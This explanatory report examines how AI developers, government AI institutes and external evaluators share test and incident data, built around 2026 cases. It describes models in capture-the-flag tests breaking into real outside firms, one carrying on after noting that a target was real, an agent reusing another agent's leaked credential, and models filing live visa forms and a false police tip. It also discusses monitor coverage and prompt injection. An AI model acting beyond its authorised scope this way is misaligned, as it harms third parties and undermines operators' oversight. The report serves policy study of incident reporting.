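# How AI developers, national AI institutes and external auditors share evaluation and incident data

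## Who holds evaluation and incident data, and who needs it

A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models and test each one for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. National institutes and external auditors also test these models. National institutes are government bodies that study the risks of AI, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States' Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called CAISI until autumn 2026. External auditors are separate from both the developers and government. Some check a developer's safety practices broadly, while those that only test models are usually called evaluators.

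AI developers, national AI institutes and external auditors produce two broad kinds of data. Evaluation data are test results and the information needed to interpret them, such as the tasks, settings, model version, active safeguards and scoring rules. Incident data are records of events in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits its operators had set. Each institution holds some of both, and much of it never reaches the others.

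### Four developers and one contractor

In the summer of 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests: Anthropic on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models that there was no internet access, but the machines had a live connection, and in a small share of runs the models attacked real targets.

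According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, Meta and Google both named the contractor behind the tests as Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up with roughly 45 employees that measures how good a model is at hacking before its release. Irregular was also Anthropic's partner, and is named in both Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the statement that OpenAI (2026) published five days later.

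Anthropic found the problem after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had played a role in a separate break-in, at the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own test transcripts on 23 July. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, and by 24 July had identified three incidents in 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incidents went back to April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed them, nor had the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach.

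The contractor, Irregular, then notified OpenAI on 29 July, and at some point before 4 August also told it about related incidents at other developers. Google heard at the end of July, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Meta said it learned of its case from Irregular but gave no date in the statement reported by Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, says Irregular informed all four developers, but if Anthropic's own dates are right, Anthropic informed Irregular.

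Google did not make its May incidents public until the Wall Street Journal asked about them in September. It said they did not warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm, and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders for finding security holes. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports a spokesperson's statement that Google had also notified authorities, but gives no date and names no authority.

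None of these company statements mentions one developer warning another directly, though developers may have been in contact privately.

I think a failure to share explains only part of this record. Between April and late July the developers had nothing to pass on, because nobody had searched the logs that held the evidence. Once Anthropic had searched them, the news reached OpenAI within five days and Google in about a week. The long delays came before anyone searched the logs and, in Google's case, before the news passed from the company to the public.

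Outsiders also had trouble working out the full extent of the incidents from what the companies released. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether any other client was affected. Irregular then published a post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates to 14 August. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", so a reader in August would reasonably have taken the list of three developers as complete, but Google's comment came five weeks after the post-mortem. Irregular also gave no total number of incidents and traced the trouble to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic described three incidents in three different scenarios.

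The number of separate incidents changes what the events are evidence of. Constantin points out that four developers separately losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can do, while one faulty test environment would reflect how a supplier was managed. One developer's records can't establish which happened.

### What each institution can see

A developer knows the most about its own models. Anthropic could read the reasoning text its models produced during the runs, so it could report that Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after writing in its reasoning that a target was real. It could also report that another model stopped, an internal research model that outsiders could not test. Developers also hold the training records, which might explain why two models act differently in the same situation, though Anthropic warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Anthropic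 did not know about its rivals' runs or, more surprisingly, about the network connection in its own contractor's test environment.

External auditors run their own tests and, if they work for several developers, can compare the results. Irregular says that it typically runs thousands of simulations before a release, often within 48 to 72 hours, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. It was the only organisation in a position to see the pattern across all four companies. According to Anews's summary of the companies' accounts, Gemini ended each intrusion once the target proved real, Opus 4.7 did not, and OpenAI's model treated its target as part of the simulation. Irregular draws no conclusion about particular models from these differences because, it says, the main target lacked common protections and most frontier models could easily have exploited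 it.

An auditor's independence is limited when the companies it tests are also its customers. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that questions remain about evaluators' independence even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with them. Auditors also depend on developers for anything beyond their own tests, and in the two cases below the developer decided what outsiders would see. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, it estimated the worst case by fine-tuning the model towards dangerous abilities. That work was too expensive to repeat, so OpenAI gave outside assessors records of the evaluation runs and details of its method, and asked for recommendations. After the July incidents, Anthropic said it was discussing a review by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which would have access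 to all transcripts and be able to sample from the relevant models.

National institutes can compare developers without having them as customers. On 25 July AISI began a cyber evaluation of models from OpenAI and a second developer, and deliberately gave the models internet access. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, OpenAI's model used an access credential that the other developer's agent had left in public. Each developer's own logs would have shown only its own model's side of that interaction. AISI detected unusual activity on 28 July, contained it within about an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August.

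Institutes may also know things about threats that no company can know, because governments hold classified intelligence on hostile states and criminal groups. There is little public evidence of how much of this intelligence reaches the people who test models. CAISSI does work with the security agencies. It wrote a set of incident practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published on 16 October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says the document draws on CAISSI's experience running secure tests of frontier models.

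Developers, national institutes and auditors do not hold all of the evidence. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga argues that a developer can see what its agent sent, but only the organisation at the other end can see what those actions did. The executive says such organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. Anthropic's earliest incidents date to April and it sent its notices on 27 July, at least 88 days later, so some of the victims' evidence may have been close to deletion or already gone.

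### The kinds of data and their users

Five kinds of data recur in these cases, and the people who could use them are often not the people who hold them.

| Kind of data | Who mainly holds it | Who else would use it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results: scores and transcripts for a given model version | Whoever ran the test, and often the developer | Institutes, to compare models; other developers, to look for the same weakness in their own |
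| Evaluation methods: tasks, prompts, network settings, safeguards, scoring rules | Evaluators, institutes and developers, each for their own tests | Auditors, to check or repeat a result; past clients, to learn whether a fault touched their runs |
| Vulnerabilities: exploitable flaws in a model, its safeguards or its surroundings | Whoever found the flaw | Anyone with the same flaw, to close it; institutes, to judge the threat |
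| Incidents: what happened, to whom, and how it ended | Developers, evaluators and victims, in pieces | Victims, to repair the damage; authorities, to oversee; other developers, to search their logs |
| Near misses: events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not | Mostly developers and evaluators | Other testers, to fix a weakness before it causes harm; institutes, to spot patterns |

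Evaluation methods were central to the Irregular case. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that an evaluator that discovers a faulty configuration months later may be unable to tell a past client whether the client's runs used it. It proposes a "receipt" for every evaluation, similar to the record that engineers keep of each software release.

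Data on near misses is the easiest to lose. The October practices define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Anthropic published how many runs it had reviewed and how many ended in a break-in, but not how many reached the internet without breaking in. That last figure would be a better measure of how often the test environment was leaking. Data could also be lost under Google's argument that a break-in without harm needs no disclosure, since Google is treating a completed intrusion much as others would treat a near miss.

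### Sharing, reporting and response

Data can leave an institution by several routes, and people often use the names for them interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include all four developers, separates them as follows:

- Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in several directions, is generally voluntary, and serves learning and prevention.
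- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria. It runs one way, usually because a law or an agreement requires it, and serves oversight.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it. It happens in real time, and the affected developer's own teams normally lead it.

The Forum gives practical reasons for keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It argues that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report. It also argues that too broad a definition of a reportable incident would bury serious reports among trivial ones, and that a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the capacity to respond. The Forum therefore assigns near misses to voluntary sharing. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so they would benefit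 from narrower duties, but the distinction between sharing and reporting does not depend on that interest.

The October practices slightly blur the distinction between sharing and reporting. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they ask organisations to share details of incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA. The government receives the information, as in reporting, but organisations provide it voluntarily.

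Most of what happened in July and August fits the scheme. Anthropic's halt to its cyber evaluations was response, Google's notice to authorities was reporting, and the white paper on safe testing that Irregular has promised would be sharing. Irregular's calls to its other customers fit less well. Like response, they were urgent and followed a specific event, but they passed news between competitors, whereas the Forum describes response in terms of a single affected developer. The Forum's members had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety-relevant information in March 2025, but none of the four developers mentions using it here. Irregular concluded that the field needs clearer ways to coordinate across organisations, including rules agreed in advance for handing over transcripts.

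The exchange of information that had the most effect in July was a public post. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and within two days Anthropic was searching its own logs, which is how all four developers learned of a fault that had gone unnoticed since April. Data-sharing agreements, audits, reporting duties, investigating commissions and joint boards are all meant to make this kind of exchange happen without relying on luck. Each can be assessed by which data it gets shared and whether anyone behaves differently as a result.

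## Why each party holds data back

Disclosing the Hugging Face break-in embarrassed OpenAI, and Anthropic was the first to benefit. OpenAI later got a warning in return, but nobody had promised it one. A developer that shares a record of its own failure is harmed immediately, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors, and it has no guarantee that they will share their own failures in return.

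### A sharing game with two developers

The example below uses invented numbers. In each period, each of two developers has one new incident record and decides whether to give it to the other. A developer that shares its record loses c, and its rival gains b. The table shows one developer's gain in a single period.

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer shares** | b − c | −c |
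| **Developer withholds** | b | 0 |

Suppose b is 10 and c is 4. If both developers share, each ends up with 6, and if neither does, each ends up with nothing. But whatever the rival does, a developer is better off by 4 if it withholds. If they choose only once, both withhold, even though both would prefer that both share. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition can change the outcome, because a developer that withholds today may lose its rival's records later. Let d be the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit of benefit next period. With d at 0.9, a benefit of 10 next period is worth 9 now. Suppose also that a developer finds out with probability p when its rival has withheld, and then stops sharing for good. Withholding saves c now and puts all future sharing at risk, which is worth d(b − c)/(1 − d) today, or 54 with these numbers. Sharing lasts only if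 the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

p ≥ c(1 − d) / (d(b − c))

With c at 4, that means a chance of discovery of at least 4 in 54, or about 7%. Other values give very different answers:

| Cost c | Benefit b | Discount factor d | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.9 | 7% |
| 8 | 10 | 0.9 | 44% |
| 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 100% |
| 8 | 20 | 0.9 | 7% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 67% |

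Doubling the cost from 4 to 8 multiplies the required chance of discovery by six, and above a cost of 9 even certain discovery isn't enough. The last row describes an impatient developer, which puts little weight on future exchanges, for example because it expects the race with its rival to end soon.

An arrangement can therefore support sharing by lowering c through legal protection for the company that shares, raising b through records that rivals can interpret and act on, or raising p through outside audits.

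The chance that others will discover a withheld record is probably low in AI today. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of the samples in the runs behind two reported cases, and Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets that a fuller reconstruction later recovered. If the developer and the victim both miss this much, a rival will struggle to notice that a record is missing. Outsiders do sometimes find undisclosed activity, though. A dataset from Transluce, an independent research lab, moved the date of the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025, before any disclosed incident.

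The illustration also leaves out false accusations. In *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) studied a repeated game with the same payoffs and any number of firms. An observer in this game can miss withholding or wrongly suspect a firm that has shared everything. If one accusation ended sharing for good, a 5% chance of a false accusation each period would end it after 20 periods on average. In their two-firm example, a bad assessment instead shifts future benefits from the accused firm to the other one. Naghizadeh and Liu proved that patient enough firms can sustain nearly full sharing this way if an independent monitor publishes imperfect assessments of them, or if the firms can tell each other what they suspect.

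A larger group could make sharing easier to sustain. If four developers each send every record to their three rivals at the same total cost of 8, each receives 30 per period instead of 10, and the required chance of discovery falls from 44% to about 4%. That figure is optimistic because more recipients create more chances for a leak, which would probably raise c, and because b would grow more slowly if the developers' records overlapped.

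### What economists found about security information

Economists studied the same problem in cybersecurity in the early 2000s, after the US government had encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), where companies exchange news of attacks. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. A firm's spending lowers its own chance of a breach, and any knowledge it shares lowers the other firm's chance too. They deliberately left out rivalry, so a breach at one firm neither helps nor hurts the other, and they assumed that sharing has no direct cost.

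If an outside body could enforce sharing for free, both firms would be better off but not necessarily more secure. Each firm spends the same or less on its own security when it can use its partner's knowledge. In one numerical example, the firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. That trade would look worse in the case of an AI developer whose failures mostly hurt other people, since the developer would keep the saving while outsiders bore the added risk.

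When the firms can choose how much to share, they share nothing, because a firm that shares lets its partner spend less on security, and the partner then has less knowledge to pass back. The equivalent among AI developers would be a company that shares its test results and finds that its rival then runs fewer tests. Gordon and colleagues note that worries about reputation and about helping competitors would give firms further reasons to withhold data.

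Limited evidence suggested that companies withheld data about security incidents. In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after an incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). One proposed remedy was to charge each member of a sharing group for the losses that other members actually suffer, minus a fixed subsidy, so that each firm would take the others' losses into account. Someone would have to verify those losses, which is already hard for stolen data and would be harder for many AI incidents.

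Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, model two firms that sell competing products and choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share before they set prices. Sharing is risky because news of a breach may leak and drive customers away, some of them to the rival. It also has a commercial benefit, since customers trust a product more when they know its maker learns from its competitors' breaches.

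Under these assumptions, the firms share some information but never all of it. Surprisingly, they share more when their products are closer substitutes. In the model, sharing raises demand for the rival's product, so the rival raises its price, which leaves the first firm under less pressure to cut its own. Larger firms also share more, because they gain more from any increase in demand.

The result depends on customers rewarding firms that share. If sharing put customers off, neither firm would share anything. Firms also have less incentive to share knowledge that makes each additional customer cheaper to serve, because a rival with lower costs can undercut them on price. Knowledge about AI safeguards that run on every query would plausibly have this effect. Even when the firms coordinate to maximise their joint profit, they share less than would be best for society, and such coordination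 can become price-fixing, which competition law forbids.

The two papers therefore reach different conclusions about competitors largely because Gal-Or and Ghose add a reward from customers. It isn't clear that AI developers' customers offer one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight had some provision for coordinating with other organisations, but the survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. This evidence is only suggestive, because a survey of reporting channels could miss private exchanges.

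### Records that can be used in court

Much of the cost c comes from the risk of being sued. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains how this risk has affected the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of real-world harms from AI that he began building in late 2018. He modelled it on aviation's accident records and hoped that companies and governments would collect and share incident data alongside him. By June 2026, they had not done so in the way he had hoped.

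An incident record documents harm, which a plaintiff suing for damages has to show. In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant internal documents from the other through discovery, so an engineer's frank account of a failure could become evidence against the company. McGregor points to the jury that found Meta and Google liable in a March 2026 trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome, and to the growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. The companies best placed to understand a failure are therefore the most reluctant to document it. Many instead collect user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

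This is an argument from incentives, and McGregor doesn't name a company that avoided writing a record for this reason. The closest precedent is in cyber insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers when they want to limit liability, and that they bury forensic findings that could show negligence. Its prediction that the same will happen in AI is plausible but rests on analogy.

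A company has to worry about regulators and prosecutors reading its incident reports, as well as plaintiffs. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Those details help other developers prevent the next incident, but they could also help build a case against the company.

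Fear of liability can also stop a company from looking for problems. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues warned in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that a legal duty to disclose safety tests might deter some developers from testing rigorously. There is no evidence that this happened with the Irregular tests. However, punishing developers for withholding records won't change the behaviour of one that never reads its logs.

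McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. Legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, might help. The advice should make each company's own products safer, but it does little for anyone else because the knowledge stays inside the company and b stays at zero.

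Governments also hold back, because collecting data on harms could increase the liabilities of powerful companies. This makes it politically harder than collecting data on software vulnerabilities, which governments have long done and which most people accept as being in everyone's interest. McGregor notes that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its authority to collect and distribute data on product hazards, and that this authority is still contested. He therefore recommends that governments start with AI security incidents and broaden out later. The risk is that they never do, and that data on harms with no security element, such as a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable teenager, stays uncollected.

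### Trade secrets, embarrassment and paperwork

Kolt and colleagues list four obstacles to sharing for developers: it could expose their intellectual property, damage their reputation, and increase their legal liability, and they would take these risks without knowing whether competitors will do the same. The first three are components of c, and the fourth is the problem in the sharing game.

Incident logs can reveal commercially sensitive information, such as what an unreleased model can do. Kolt and colleagues suggest describing the dangerous behaviour while leaving out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. They also suggest removing the developer's name from some reports, but admit that readers might still guess it from the evaluations described.

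*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) goes further to protect privacy and proposes replacing narrative with standard categories, each broad enough to contain a reasonable number of reports. Because there are only a few frontier developers, categories that broad might hide important details. In July, for example, other developers would not have learned from a category such as "evaluation failure" that they should check their test machines for an internet connection.

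Embarrassment is harder to measure, but a case from October 2026 shows that the prospect of bad press doesn't always keep a company quiet. Hoefer recounts that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department during testing in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Anthropic might have escaped that criticism altogether by saying nothing, but it disclosed the incident, along with 20 incomplete visa applications that a model had submitted to a live State Department website. It filed for a public share offering the same month.

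Reporting also takes time. The forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed had 7 to 53 fields, and a researcher whose discovery affects several developers may have to fill in several forms. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. For some material, such as sexual images of children generated by a model, holding the evidence may be a crime, and few systems include guidance on handling it. Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required fields that can send one report to many recipients, which should make reporting easier, though they haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports.

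### The case against sharing

The sharing game includes only the costs and benefits to the two developers. Sharing can leave other people worse off, so more sharing isn't always better, even when b is larger than c.

Details of vulnerabilities are the clearest example. Anyone who learns of a flaw can exploit it until someone fixes it, and the same flaw may exist in several models. Longpre and colleagues want more sharing but accept that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers. They designed their system not to store reports.

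In cybersecurity, a leaked report can expose a flaw and also discourage people from reporting others. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how a hacker intercepted documents from CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, and posted details of a serious bug in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list. Separately, in 2003, the security company Next Generation Software Services accused CERT of passing the company's reports to third parties and cut ties with it.

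Sharing can also spread knowledge of how to build or use dangerous capabilities. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, explains that testers often need special methods to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, and that someone else could use the same methods to cause harm. Even a result shared without the methods may lead a competitor or a hostile state to pursue a line of research it would otherwise have ignored. Such knowledge is hard to separate from safety research, because work that makes a system safer often makes it more reliable and therefore more useful.

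Test questions lose value when they circulate. If a question and its answer end up in a later model's training data, the model may score well from memory, and the test no longer measures the ability it was designed to measure. This can happen by accident after publication, or on purpose if a developer trains on questions that an evaluator has given it. Keeping questions secret protects the test, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions were any good. The problem is most severe with classified tests. A government that builds a test from secret intelligence about weapons may be able to tell a developer that its model failed without being able to show anyone at the company the question.

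Thurnherr adds that some duplication is useful. If national institutes all adopt the same methods, they may all miss the same problem. Gordon and colleagues similarly found that firms with access to a partner's knowledge tend to do less of their own work.

These are good reasons to limit detail and choose recipients carefully, but they rarely justify complete silence. At the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants favoured sharing general insights widely and detailed scenarios and parameters only with trusted technical bodies. That approach would have suited the Irregular incidents. A warning to check whether test machines could reach the internet would have shown other developers exactly where to look while giving an attacker very little. Google did not cite the risk of misuse as its reason for keeping its May incidents private.

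Keeping a flaw secret also protects people only until someone else discovers it. Publishing a technique that defeats the safeguards of several models would be reckless, but keeping it from the other affected developers leaves their users exposed. Competitors may therefore most need a private warning when publishing the flaw would be most dangerous.

### What institutes and auditors have to lose

National institutes have no competing products, but they depend on developers for information. Thurnherr points out that companies might stop giving the British and American institutes information if the institutes shared it too widely, at least where no law requires companies to provide it. For an institute, much of the risk of sharing is therefore losing future access. In the repeated game, developers keep sharing because the other side may stop if they don't, and the same threat can also keep an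 institute from passing on what it knows.

She sorts information by whether it includes trade secrets and whether a leak would spread dangerous capabilities or harm national security. On that basis, she thinks the two institutes should freely share evaluation standards, software for running tests and definitions of incidents with their foreign counterparts. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed evaluation methods and the results of tests on released models. Test results for unreleased models and detailed reports of cyber incidents at major developers should not go to the wider group by default, though she allows that some trusted allies might receive sensitive material.

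Thurnherr describes her framework as provisional, but it shows that the easiest information to share is mostly about how to test, while much of what other institutes would need in order to act is about particular models and failures. An institute could share its standards freely and still leave its counterparts unaware of a fault in a model that people in their countries are about to use.

Besides the awkwardness of being paid by the companies they test, auditors have commercial reasons to hold data back. Their scenarios and methods are part of what they sell, and their contracts may forbid them to share what they learn. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists contractual constraints, competition law and liability among the legal barriers to sharing. Irregular's wait for its clients' comments shows how clients can control how quickly the public gets information that several companies might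 need.

An evaluator may also hold data back because sharing it would reveal its own mistake. Telling every past client about a faulty test environment means admitting to all of them at once that their results may be unreliable. The workshop participants said that anyone who reveals a risk before a fix exists, whether a developer, an evaluator or a government body, may face legal or reputational consequences for a danger they only pointed out. Participants suggested safe harbours, which are legal promises not to use good-faith reports against the reporter, as one way to reduce those consequences.

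## Shared definitions and comparable results

Legal protection might persuade developers to share more records, but recipients also need to know what each record counts. TechRadar's security executive writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and estimates that the number is probably over 80. Undisclosed cases could explain the gap, but it also depends on what qualifies as an incident and whether 20 forms submitted by one model count as one incident or 20.

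### The visa applications

The 20 forms were incomplete visa applications that one of Anthropic's models filed during testing. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that a State Department official counted 19 applications in August and one in May. The official said that the department had not processed any of the applications and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

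News reports disagree on when an Anthropic AI agent filed 20 US visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and the last to May 2026, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them all to 2026. Anthropic told the department in October 2026, so most of the applications went unreported for either two months or fourteen. Anthropic's public report didn't name the website, so readers had to match its account with the department's figures.

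The table applies the main definitions of an AI incident to this case.

| Source of the definition | What counts as an incident | Do the visa applications count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49), "serious incident" | An incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | No |
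| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights, resulting in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises; loss of control causing death or bodily injury; or a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
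| New York's RAISE Act as passed in 2025, "safety incident" | Critical harm; or one of four kinds of event, including a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, that gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Probably not |
| OECD, "AI incident" | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | No, but probably an "AI hazard" |
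| NIST, NSA and CISA practices of October 2026, "control incident" | Significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that its operator imposed to limit the task or ensure human oversight | Yes, if the actions were "significant" |

The EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models use the Article 3(49) definition. The visa applications do not meet it because nobody has identified a harm of the kinds it lists. The clause on fundamental rights comes closest to covering them. If a model had used real people's details to file applications with a European consulate, a regulator might argue that it had breached data protection law. The EU's code of practice for these models also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but submitting a public form without compromising the site is hard to describe as one.

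California's law covers loss of control, which is roughly what happened here, only where it causes death or bodily injury. The clause on deception doesn't require an injury, but no public account suggests that the model deceived Anthropic. That clause also requires the event to show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, which California defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. On the public facts, the July break-ins at outside companies probably fall outside California's definition too.

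The RAISE Act as passed in 2025 came closer to covering the visa case. The model acted autonomously and not at a user's request, so coverage depended on whether this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A model that finds the real page when a practice page is broken might do the same where the stakes are higher, but 20 incomplete forms are weak evidence of that. New York later amended the Act, replacing its definition of an incident with one modelled on California's, which the visa case clearly does not meet.

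The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has a second category, the AI hazard, for events that cause no harm but could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A model submitting official forms without being asked fits this definition fairly easily.

### "Uninstructed" and "significant"

Of these definitions, only the one in the October 2026 practices covers the visa case, because it doesn't require harm. Hoefer notes that it applies whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. It does require the agent's actions to be uninstructed, which National Law Review explains as meaning that neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed them. The visa case seems to meet this condition, because Anthropic told the model to use a practice form and the model used a real one.

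The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model opened a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form. Anthropic said the model appeared to be producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. A developer could argue that the model was simply following bad instructions. On that reading, a fabricated murder tip would not be a control incident, while an incomplete visa form would.

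The word "significant" is even more open to dispute. Anthropic put these events among its "lower-severity cases" and said they had minimal real-world impact. The White House's Super Intelligence Force described them as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems, according to HuffPost Greece. If the developer decides which incidents are significant, it will probably count fewer than the government would.

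TechRadar's executive objects to a different part of the definition. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions, for example in a web page, and an agent follows them. The practices treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they don't count as a control incident. The affected organisation may suffer the same damage whether the agent was manipulated or acted without instruction. Leaving either kind of event out of the records would be a mistake, but there is good reason to record them separately. A developer would respond to an attack by making the model harder to manipulate, and to an uninstructed action by changing the model's training or tightening its limits.

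US government staff had used a different definition five months earlier. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented two working categories from NIST, the US standards agency, and its AI institute. The first was attacks that compromise the security of an AI system, including prompt injection. The second was "AI-induced incidents", in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. The visa case fits neither category, so incident counts would be higher under the October definition than under the May one even if the models had behaved identically.

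NIST's older definition of a *security incident* might cover the visa case, but from the State Department's side. It includes violations of a system's acceptable use policies, as well as threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system's information. Whether the applications count would then depend on the website's terms of use, which have little to do with how the model behaved.

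"Near miss" also means different things in different schemes. In the October practices, it is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Since a control incident need not harm anyone, a near miss can be two steps away from harm, whereas an OECD hazard is one step away. The visa case is therefore an incident under the October practices but close to a near miss under the OECD's definitions. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive uses "near miss" for an event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented or didn't materialise. Adding up near misses from several countries would combine these different kinds of event.

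### Recording facts before labels

Lawmakers have good reasons to set different thresholds in different laws. A duty to notify a regulator, backed by penalties, should cover fewer events than a voluntary scheme for learning from mistakes. Institutions could still compare their records if each record contained the facts that every definition depends on. For the visa case, these would include what Anthropic told the model to do, which limit the model crossed, how many forms it submitted, who received them, what harm followed, and when Anthropic found out. Regulators in Brussels and Sacramento could then apply their own tests to the same record.

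The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, takes roughly this approach, with 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. Participants at NIST's May workshop also asked for common reporting formats and consistent terminology, according to ExecutiveGov. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) goes further, arguing that no standards exist for AI incidents and that transparency efforts will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting incidents and analysing them afterwards. The October practices, published four days later, partly fill this gap with a definition and a list of evidence to preserve, but they are voluntary and cover mainly training and evaluation.

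NIST may also end up with several formats for recording incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan to update the agency's general guidance with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The plan also includes separate principles for highly capable agents. All three could apply if an attacker's prompt started an agent on a task and the agent then went further than the attacker asked. If each had its own form, an investigator would have to decide what caused the event before choosing where to record it.

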